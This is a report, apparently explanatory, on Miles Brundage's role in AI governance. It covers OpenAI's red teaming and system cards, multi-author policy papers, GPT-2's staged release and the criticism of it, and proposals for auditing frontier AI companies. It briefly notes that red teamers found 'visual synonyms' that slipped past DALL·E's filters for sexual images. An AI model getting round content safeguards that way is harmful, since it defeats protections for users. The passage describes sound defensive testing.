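# Miles Brundage's influence on AI governance, and the criticisms of it

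## Who Miles Brundage is, and the people and practices shaped at OpenAI

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. From 2018 to 2024 he worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and he ran its policy research for part of that time. AI policy, also called AI governance, covers the decisions companies and governments make about building, releasing and regulating AI. Brundage entered the field before most of its current organisations existed. Much of his influence has come through staff he managed, co-authors he brought together, and colleagues who turned shared ideas into company practice.

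Miles Brundage worked in energy before moving to AI. He told Wiblin (2017) in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that AI policy looked more neglected than energy policy and potentially very important. According to his personal website, he took a degree in political science at George Washington University, spent two years at ARPA-E (the US Department of Energy's agency for early-stage energy research), and then began a doctorate at Arizona State University on the social side of science and technology. He was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for the study of very large risks, from 2016 to 2018, and had moved to OpenAI by the time he finished the doctorate in 2019. At OpenAI he was first a research scientist on the policy team, then Head of Policy Research, and finally Senior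 Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the executives and the board. He left in October 2024.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Brundage uses the term but thinks it suggests too sharp a threshold. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the companies that build them. Race dynamics arise when competition between those companies, or between countries, rewards speed over caution. Brundage told Wiblin in 2017 that if safety measures slow a system down or make it weaker, a developer who fears losing the lead has a reason to skimp on them. He suggested letting developers have the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring, though he said the idea was not fully worked out.

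Daily work at OpenAI also involves red teaming and system cards. Red teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

### The people

Brundage writes in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he managed "dozens of people" at the company. He names very few of them, so tracing them means working from author credits, short biographies and passing remarks.

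Pamela Mishkin is the clearest case. Brundage writes that Mishkin led the Economic Research team, which was a sub-team of his AGI Readiness team until shortly before he left. Mishkin also led the work on GPT-4's economic impact and on overreliance, people's tendency to trust a model too much. In October 2024 the economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Where Mishkin works in 2026 is unclear.

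Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to set up safety policies for the API, the service through which outside developers use the company's models. Campbell then moved to Policy Research, worked closely with Brundage on governance and AGI readiness, and came to lead a group there that Roots of Progress' *Rosie Campbell* calls Policy Frontiers. Since Brundage headed Policy Research, Campbell very probably reported to him, directly or through someone else. But Campbell was already in the field before working with Brundage. MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*, a mentor's profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists earlier jobs as Head of Safety-Critical AI at the Partnership on AI and assistant director of an AI safety centre at Berkeley. Campbell is now managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI consciousness and welfare.

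The evidence shows only that Brundage worked with Steven Adler, Girish Sastry and Cullen O'Keefe. Adler spent four years at OpenAI and led safety research and programmes for product launches, according to *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) in *Fortune*. Sastry worked on safety and policy evaluations for GPT-4. O'Keefe helped forecast whether releasing GPT-4 would speed up competition between developers. All three contributed to the GPT-4 system card, as did Brundage. Any of them may have reported to him for a time, but no public document shows this.

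Adler, O'Keefe and Sastry kept working with Brundage, co-authoring *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which he led after leaving OpenAI. Its title page lists Adler at Clear-Eyed AI, O'Keefe at the Institute for Law and AI, and Sastry as independent. They no longer share an employer with Brundage or answer to him, so their choice to work on his project is better evidence of his personal influence than a reporting line would be.

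There is no comparable evidence that Brundage trained anyone at Oxford, where his fellowship was a junior post he took up while still a doctoral student. He did hold a workshop on the misuse of AI, which led to a well-known report in 2018, and he wrote a guide to careers in AI policy for 80,000 Hours.

He has continued to give career advice ever since, "several times a week" by his own count. In *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, Brundage (2024) replaces his older advice, which he calls basically obsolete. The post first appeared on Medium in April 2024, and he put it on Substack on 23 October. His main observation about the job market is that it has too few senior researchers who can work independently and mentor others, and many junior applicants for each post. He admits that this is an impression not based on data. Much of his advice is practical. He tells readers to experiment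 with AI systems directly because reading about them is not enough, to write short informal pieces as well as papers, and to publish while a decision is still open, since a paper may be less useful in February than in January.

Brundage also mentors more formally, through MATS. Its profile, *Miles Brundage (Miles)*, lists his areas as policy and governance, technical AI governance and forecasting. The profile doesn't list anyone he has mentored, and nobody seems to have counted how many people entered the field because of the career posts, so his reach as an adviser is plausible but unmeasured. Campbell now mentors in the same programme.

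In his career advice, Brundage warns that fair credit is uncommon in policy work, because documents go out without authors' names or under the name of someone who did not draft them. He tells newcomers to keep their own list of work that has their "fingerprints" on it. That is sensible advice for a job hunt, but it leaves outsiders relying heavily on what people say about themselves, which affects everything else in this report.

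### Red teaming and system cards

Brundage's largest claim about company practice is that his teams were responsible for "starting our external red teaming program" and for driving the first several system cards. The Institute for Progress, a think tank where he is a fellow, says in its biography *Miles Brundage* that he managed the team that developed the red teaming programme. A fellow's biography is hardly an independent source, so the credits on the documents themselves are a better test.

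*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company's red teaming programme works. Staff decide which risks to test and recruit outside experts to match. They choose which version of the model to give the experts, depending on whether they want to learn what it can do without safeguards or check that the finished model's safeguards hold. They write instructions, provide an interface and collect the results. Afterwards they turn some of the findings into automated tests, which are easy to rerun on later models.

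Ahmad and colleagues date the practice to DALL·E 2, the image generator that OpenAI launched in 2022. Red teamers working on the DALL·E systems found "visual synonyms" that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company brought in more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 and used their findings to make the model better at refusing requests for dangerous chemicals. The Financial Times (2023) reported that the testers each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work over several months, and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

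Brundage was involved at the start, as one of the five people who wrote the DALL·E 2 risk document, with Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Gretchen Krueger and Sastry. On GPT-4, Sandhini Agarwal and Krueger co-led the system card and Ahmad led the expert red teaming. Brundage is one of 42 people credited for the card and its analysis of broader impacts, one of three credited for the study of overreliance, and one of the many employees who attacked the model in-house. Others also led the work on GPT-4V, the version that accepts images. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) lists Agarwal as policy research lead, Ahmad as red teaming lead, Campbell as one of three red teaming leaders, and Brundage as one of six policy researchers.

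The claim holds up as Brundage wrote it, with the teams as its subject. Brundage headed the Policy Research team, and OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024) confirms that Ahmad belonged to it. The claim would not hold up if it said that Brundage personally built the programme or wrote the cards. If one person deserves the credit for external red teaming at OpenAI, the documents suggest it is Ahmad. Credits rarely list a manager's contributions, such as hiring, protecting people's time, and arguing with executives before a launch. Brundage may therefore have done more than the credits suggest, but there is no good way to tell how much.

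Brundage joined a policy group under Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of its rival Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview from the day in 2019 when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, Clark, Brundage and their colleague Amanda Askell discuss how a company should handle such a release. OpenAI then made preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3, while Clark and Askell were still there, and for the coding model Codex. Ahmad and colleagues say that these assessments prepared the way for external red teaming. Clark had left well before DALL·E 2 and did not create the red teaming programme, but he helped build the team that did.

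OpenAI would probably have ended up doing something like this without Brundage. Security engineers had red-teamed software for decades, and OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* describes how the company's own red teaming grew gradually from in-house testing to a group of outside experts. Researchers at Anthropic also published a red teaming study in 2022. The team didn't invent the system card either. A footnote in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* acknowledges existing "model cards and system cards" as the inspiration. The team more likely contributed to timing and example, since OpenAI had working procedures in place when governments went looking for some. In his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, President Biden directed the US standards agency NIST to write guidelines on red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues say that NIST was to draw partly on the methods of labs like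 OpenAI, though they are OpenAI staff describing OpenAI's influence.

They also acknowledge that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and some way of holding a company to account for the risks that testers find. An invited expert can report that a model does something dangerous, but the company still decides whether it is dangerous enough to delay the launch. Brundage's later work on auditing starts from roughly this problem.

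### Megapapers

A system card pools the work of many people from many disciplines, but usually inside one company. A megapaper does this across organizations. In *Megapapers and How to Write Them*, a post from August 2025, Brundage defines a megapaper as a report with roughly 20 or more authors, 15 or more institutions and 10 or more disciplines, from at least two of academia, industry, government and civil society. He says he has spent thousands of hours on them.

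The post is mostly a manual for writing megapapers. A small core group settles on a thesis, often around a workshop, and recruits authors who know things the core group does not. Each section gets an owner, and one or two people regularly edit the whole text so that it doesn't become a collection of separate essays. The group plans the launch early and afterwards looks after the community that has formed around the paper. Brundage wants firm central control, but he doesn't consider it a real megapaper if a few people write everything and the rest lend their names.

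He also says openly that the purpose is partly to inform and partly to persuade. His goals have included "legitimizing an area of study or a category of policy interventions". A long and varied author list signals that the topic matters, because many busy people gave up their time for it. He says AI can already do some of the synthesis but cannot provide that signal.

Three reports with Brundage as first author show how the method has developed. They cover the malicious use of AI (2018), how AI developers can make claims that outsiders can verify (2020), and auditing (2026).

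| Report | Authors | Institutions | Authors also on the previous report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, 2018 | 26 | 14 | n/a |
| Verifiable claims, 2020 | 59 | about 30 | 10 |
| Frontier AI auditing, 2026 | 48 | 27 | 7 |

The counts in the last column include Brundage. The nine others on both the 2018 and 2020 reports were Shahar Avin, Haydn Belfield, Clark, Allan Dafoe, Peter Eckersley, Carrick Flynn, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Paul Scharre and Helen Toner. The six others on both the 2020 and 2026 reports were Markus Anderljung, Yoshua Bengio, O'Keefe, Sastry, Charlotte Stix and Adrian Weller. Brundage is the only person on all three reports.

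Brundage says it is "not an accident" that the same names recur across megapapers, since writing one creates a tight-knit group. The three author lists only partly support this. A small core carries over from each report to the next, but it has changed completely over eight years. The lists fit better with an organiser who assembles a new coalition for each topic and brings a few people along than with a closed circle of friends signing one another's papers. Some of the recruits came through the work at OpenAI. José Hernández-Orallo, for example, tested GPT-4 as an outside red teamer and is an author of the 2026 paper.

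The mix of employers has also changed. OpenAI staff helped write the 2018 and 2020 reports. The 2026 paper has no author affiliated with a frontier AI company, which makes it more independent of the firms that would be audited under its proposals. The 27 institutions represented are not all disinterested, though. They include METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, which test AI systems or other products for safety, and some of these could expect more work if audits became routine. That is no reason to dismiss their views, since they know how such testing works in practice.

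A note on the first page of the 2026 paper says that each author contributed substantially to at least one section, and that being an author "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper", except for Brundage, the corresponding author. Authorship does not commit anyone's employer either. Brundage recommends this kind of wording in the megapaper post, and jokes that it has saved a thousand conversations with legal departments. He says it gives the host organisations "some plausible deniability" if a paper causes controversy.

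This is a reasonable arrangement, and without it many people in companies and governments could not take part. But it is in tension with the case for megapapers. In the same post, Brundage says that their weight comes from many authors of different backgrounds "endorsing a certain set of conclusions", which, according to the note, they have not necessarily done. Formal peer review does not make up for this, because he considers it probably a waste of time for papers this broad and prefers to have specialists check particular sections informally. A policymaker reading the 2026 paper can fairly infer that 47 people besides Brundage thought frontier AI auditing was worth serious work, and that people with relevant knowledge checked the parts. The policymaker cannot tell from the author list whether Bengio, for example, agrees with a given recommendation.

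## Whether to publish risky AI research: GPT-2 and the charge of hype

Brundage's first megapaper, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It covers deliberate misuse of AI rather than accidents. Brundage and his colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and they sorted the threats into three areas: digital security (such as automated hacking and scam emails tailored to each victim), physical security (attacks with drones or hijacked self-driving cars) and political security (mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video). In all three, they expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and harder to trace, and to make some new ones possible.

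*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take seriously that AI is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for good or harm. More kinds of people should join the discussion. And the field should adopt practices from others that had dealt with dual-use research for longer. AI researchers in 2018 published almost everything, often with the code, and usually held work back only to protect intellectual property. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in an important system normally gives the developers time to fix it before publishing. Biologists had argued for years over research that makes an organism more dangerous in order to study it.

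The report lists options to look into, but doesn't propose a rule about what to publish. The options are assessing risks before publication, sharing some results only with trusted organisations, and "central access", where customers use a model over the internet without getting a copy. The report expresses doubt that limiting the spread of code would stop determined, well-funded attackers. It also warns against citing misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is competition. Both points came up again a year later.

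Others had worried about this before them. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, traces the phrase "malicious use of AI" to a 2016 post by the researcher Ian Goodfellow. One of the 2018 report's authors, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" when it comes to publication norms, the shared expectations about what researchers should publish, when, and to whom. OpenAI used GPT-2 to try to change those norms by example.

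### The staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given a few lines about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story for several paragraphs and invented a plausible Bolivian biologist. On familiar topics, it produced reasonable text about half the time.

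OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withheld the training code, the dataset and the full model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI did this because people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model and was trying to gain time.

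Shevlane's interviews show why OpenAI staff decided to withhold the model. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people saying not to release it before the US midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was generating fake news about Brexit and was startled by how good it had become. Fear of misuse was one motive, but Cameron said that withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing", a way to start changing norms before the stakes were high. OpenAI also wanted to frame the subject before somebody else did, because in January 2019 Google researchers had described generating realistic long articles as an exciting application of their own work.

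The February announcement contained no schedule for further releases. In May OpenAI said it would use staged release, which means publishing a model in steps, from smaller to larger versions, while watching for misuse.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version published | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of output from all four sizes; larger models for selected partners |
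| August | 774 million | Model legal agreement for sharing; technical report |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (full model) | Detector for text written by GPT-2 |

OpenAI first listed the two smallest GPT-2 models as having 117 million and 345 million parameters. Synced (2019), an AI news site, reported the final release the day it came out.

Four institutions studied the models while OpenAI held the largest one back. Cornell examined whether people believed the generated text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the models. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text. OpenAI published its findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) and two shorter posts.

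In the first Cornell study, which OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the figure measures the model with a human editor. In a later Cornell survey, described in OpenAI's November post, readers rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning is fair but limited, because a company that releases in steps will often find that the next step adds little to what is already public. The scores don't show how releasing the full model would have compared with releasing nothing.

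The Middlebury team showed that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material and getting usable propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it said that it could not be aware of every threat. It had found people discussing spam and phishing, but no working code and no actual cases. Detection was only a partial defence. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, while in August the company had estimated that a detector in real use would need 99.9% or better.

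As of August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size version. Some groups deliberately held back. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington kept the largest versions of Grover, their own news-writing model, off the internet but gave them to researchers who asked. Connor Leahy announced a replication and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). But by the end of August Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, had released an open version. Shevlane estimates the whole effort delayed public access to a model of this quality by about four to seven months, and calls it a partial success.

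Brundage is listed sixth of seven authors on the February announcement, first of eight on the May update that introduced staged release, and second on the *Release Strategies* report. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote at the time that the lead author of the malicious use report "was heavily involved in the decision". But Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, also signed the 2018 report and the February announcement, and Cameron described the decision as taking shape while many employees tried the model. Author order is weak evidence, but it suggests that Brundage contributed most to turning a refusal to publish into a plan for publishing gradually.

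### The objections

Critics criticized OpenAI and hardly ever Brundage. They had three complaints, which are often lumped together as "hype" even though one could be right and another wrong.

One criticism was that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get publicity. Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning education group fast.ai, reported that most academics working on language thought so, because the model was a larger version of something already published and secrecy made it look special. CSET also found many machine learning researchers who saw a deliberate effort to attract attention. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted" (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

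Shevlane explains well why the charge came so easily. Researchers get credit for creating new and powerful capabilities, which are also the ones that could be dangerous, so a lab that calls its model unusually risky is also calling it unusually good, whether or not it means to. This doesn't clear OpenAI, because Cameron's account shows that the company wanted attention, at least for the issue of publication norms, and a nonprofit that needed donations benefited from publicity. Lowe, a doctoral student who had been an intern at the company, concedes in the post *OpenAI's GPT-2* that outsiders couldn't know its main motive. Lowe believed in its good faith partly from knowing the people. For readers who don't know them, the best evidence against a pure stunt is that OpenAI published its doubts along with its warning, then spent nine months collecting evidence and released the model when it found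 little misuse.

The complaint about replication and openness is stronger. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that withholding the model stopped independent researchers from studying the risks OpenAI had named. It also feared that private labs, which already had commercial reasons to keep data and code private, would take the decision as permission to publish less. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of Grover, told Shevlane that not releasing was the greatest danger, because researchers would then have no defence ready when attackers built better models. Cohen made much the same case for an open version, arguing that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting text they had generated.

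Howard estimated that training a copy would cost roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily pay that, but a small organisation hoping to build defences might not be able to. Howard still saw value in a couple of months' warning and ended up undecided. In May, OpenAI met part of the objection by giving its partners the larger models, but most of the researchers who wanted them did not get access. Shevlane finds that OpenAI chose to limit the model's spread when doing so conflicted with wider access for researchers.

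The EFF also attacked the comparison with computer security. OpenAI had called its approach "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a flaw quiet until someone fixes it. The EFF was right that the comparison fit poorly, because no vendor can fix the public's willingness to believe fake news, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publishing the rest. The analogy was the kind of borrowing from computer security that the 2018 report had recommended.

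The third complaint concerned the press. OpenAI let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, when academics had no access, and one of the resulting headlines was a call to brace for the "robot apocalypse". The EFF criticized the company for offering a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a serious risk assessment, which left outsiders unable to judge how alarming the model was. Lowe agreed that media distortion of AI research was a real problem and noted that OpenAI had sought the coverage. OpenAI didn't write the headlines, and its post listed the model's failings, such as writing about fires burning under water. But it chose who saw the model first, and it should have included people able to test it properly.

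OpenAI had defenders too. CSET describes the reaction in AI policy circles as largely positive, even among people who thought GPT-2 itself was not especially risky but liked the precedent. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, wrote the fullest defence in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, answering an open letter that asked the company to publish. Zelikman worried mainly that a model could cheaply fake grassroots support by writing thousands of different comments in favour of any cause. He expected someone to copy GPT-2 within months but still supported withholding it, because he thought the field needed practice on a case where mistakes would do little harm. Peter Eckersley, who had co-authored the 2018 report while at the EFF, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had been "a useful experiment". By then he worked at the Partnership on AI, an industry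 and civil society group whose members included OpenAI.

### A dispute about the history

In March 2025, after Brundage had left, OpenAI explained its approach to GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once imagined AGI arriving in a sudden jump, and it thought practising for that meant treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now expected gradual progress and preferred "iterative deployment", which meant releasing a system, learning from how people used it, and improving the next one.

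Brundage publicly objected to OpenAI's new account of its safety history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. Brundage wrote that none of this depended on the idea of a sudden jump to AGI. He was more worried that the new account seemed to set up a burden of proof for later decisions, under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

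The documents from 2019 mostly support him about the motive. OpenAI's February post is about spam, impersonation and fake news, and doesn't mention a sudden leap to AGI. OpenAI does have a point that GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal. Clark told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that a field hoping to build AGI would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating them. But rehearsing also makes sense if progress is gradual. Cameron argued that AI was improving quickly every year and that norms take time to change.

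Brundage's "100%" goes too far, though. His description fits the nine months as a whole better than it fits the first announcement. In February OpenAI said it was not releasing the trained model, and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release in May, after the criticism.

OpenAI seems to have softened its account of GPT-2 slightly. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version that describes the caution as "disproportionate" and says OpenAI "didn't release the model". The version now on OpenAI's site uses "outsized" and "initially didn't release" instead. By adding "initially", OpenAI concedes part of Brundage's point, although nothing shows that his complaint prompted the change.

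The lack of observed harm suggests that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. The full model has been public since November 2019 without causing the flood of machine-written propaganda that people feared. Mowshowitz, who defends OpenAI's decision to stage the release, says that the effect of releasing GPT-2 was "nothing". OpenAI's monitoring would have missed a careful propagandist, but a large effect would have been hard to miss for years. No one can credit the staged release with preventing a disaster either, because the delay was only a few months and the model did little damage afterwards.

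This evidence doesn't settle whether the decision was reasonable, because OpenAI didn't have it in February 2019. A few months' delay slowed researchers somewhat and annoyed many of them, but publishing the weights was irreversible. Given the uncertainty, a short delay was defensible, and finding no harm at the end of it is a normal result for a precaution. The announcement was the weak part, because its risk assessment was thin and it included demonstrations for journalists. Brundage is right that GPT-2 is a poor argument for demanding proof of harm before a company slows down.

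OpenAI's later practice is also closer to his view than its 2025 account of its history is. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for long tasks, paused their access when it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, and restored limited access after adding safeguards. OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment.

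### From published weights to controlled access

From June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an API instead of repeating the GPT-2 procedure. Customers sent text to the model and got text back, while the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. This let OpenAI monitor how people used the model, set rules and cut off anyone who broke them, none of which is possible once people have downloaded the weights. OpenAI later wrote that misuse through the API "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

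API access is a form of the "central access" that Brundage and his co-authors had suggested exploring in 2018, and it has become the usual way for leading companies to offer their strongest models. But GPT-2 probably didn't cause this. As Brundage and his colleagues noted at the time, companies already sold image recognition and similar services this way. An API brings in money and keeps the model away from competitors, so OpenAI had good reasons to build one even without concerns about misuse. Brundage and his colleagues' warning about safety being used as an excuse therefore applies here.

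Staged release of weights has had less influence. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a small version of its text generator in 2019, citing the sizes of GPT-2 and Grover that were then public. Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's *Release Strategies* report, reviewed the method in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) and found that some researchers still recommended it. She also described a case in which it failed. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service in 2022 before publishing the weights, and someone leaked them after 12 days.

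The argument over withholding AI models returned in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its ability to hack software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own systems. People again asked whether the danger was hype, and the research group Epoch AI took up the question in June. The comparison with computer security works much better here than for GPT-2, because software flaws have vendors who can fix them. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards, so this restriction was temporary too.

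The clearest link between the two cases is that Amodei and Clark, who signed both the malicious use report and the GPT-2 announcement, went on to co-found Anthropic, which Amodei runs. They had tried withholding a model before and knew how people would react. Still, Anthropic could have arrived at Project Glasswing from ordinary security practice alone, and there is no sign that Brundage had any part in it. Earlier, he and others had helped make withholding a model something an AI company could openly consider.

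*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on large general-purpose models, recommends audits during a staged release and suggests that a neutral board, not the developer, should choose who gets early access. Otherwise auditors may fear losing their access if they publish something unflattering. This proposal, which built on GPT-2, has not been put into practice. In 2026 Anthropic chose the organisations that could use Mythos Preview, just as OpenAI had chosen its own partners in 2019.

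## Making AI companies' safety claims checkable by outsiders

When OpenAI reported in 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse, outsiders mostly had to take its word. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) took up that problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but they thought principles alone would not earn trust. They compared AI with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, institutions and technology behind airline safety, not because of the company's publicity about it.

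As a remedy, the report proposed verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument. For example, "Outside experts tested this model for six weeks before release" qualifies if someone can look at the records, but "We take safety seriously" doesn't. Brundage and his co-authors expected better evidence than companies usually gave, but not certainty.

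Brundage and his colleagues also hoped that checking would reduce the pressure on developers to race one another. Suppose a developer promises to spend three extra months testing a model. A careless rival can make the same promise, skip the tests and release first. If nobody can tell who kept the promise, the careful developer loses time without getting credit, and its promise gives rivals no reason to slow down. If developers can check on one another, each can slow down with less fear that the others are neglecting safety. Brundage and his colleagues added that some important claims can't be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to give companies reasons to behave well.

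They proposed ten mechanisms, some of which already existed.

| Type | Mechanism | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing | Early voluntary assessments; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
| Institutional | Red teaming | Common at leading companies; quality depends on the testers |
| Institutional | Bounties for finding bias and safety flaws | OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders to break safeguards |
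| Institutional | Sharing AI incidents | A public database exists; Illinois law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents |
| Software | Audit trails | Tamper-evident logs of AI development remain a goal for future audits |
| Software | Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Needed for deep audits that are not yet feasible |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Part of a 2026 test of a Google model |
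| Hardware | Secure hardware | Part of the same test |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | Still difficult; auditors mostly have to trust company figures |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | The US began a pilot programme in 2024 |

The report didn't cause all of this. On auditing, it recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits. Brundage and his co-authors wrote that the money could come from the audited companies, the wider industry, taxpayers or another source, but they didn't choose among them.

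### Auditing companies as well as models

Brundage returned to auditing after leaving OpenAI. He co-founded AVERI in 2025 and launched it in January 2026 alongside the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he points to the 2020 report as an early clue to what the institute would do.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing in the 2026 paper as independent checking of a frontier company's safety and security claims and practices, using non-public information. It covers misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They want private organisations to do most of the auditing, both because governments struggle to hire enough experts and to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI oversight. Governments would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. They recommend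 a body like the one the US created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

Their main reason for auditing whole companies is that a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of its developer. An auditor may find that the public chatbot is well controlled but miss a riskier model that staff use internally. The company may later connect the chatbot to a new tool or loosen a filter, making the finding out of date even though the model hasn't changed. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. Good safeguards on the public product also achieve little if a thief can copy the weights and run the model without those safeguards. Auditors therefore need to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

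Because there is so much to inspect, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can justify. The paper's cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
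| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; about $1 million or more | Some access to model internals; safety documents, computing records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; whether the company followed its policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; power to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or the hardware supply |
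| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. In January they thought AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of 2026. They were much less sure about the higher levels, which they thought might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. It is hard for auditors to know whether a company has shown them everything, since an employee could, for example, carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

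This is a problem for the 2020 argument about races. Customers can learn a good deal from AAL-1 or AAL-2 about whether a company is careless, but a rival who suspects cheating learns much less, because auditors at both levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and his co-authors concede that even AAL-3 would not satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes are very high, and they suggest AAL-4 for verifying an agreement between the United States and China. The audits feasible now are therefore more useful to customers and insurers than to competitors who distrust each other. They may still discourage some corner-cutting, since a company that opens its records is more likely to get caught.

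A high assurance level means that the auditor has good grounds for its conclusion, not that the company is safe. The conclusion could be that the company fully complied with a weak policy. The paper acknowledges that auditors need meaningful standards to check against, and that existing laws contain few.

### The double-blind test of a Google model

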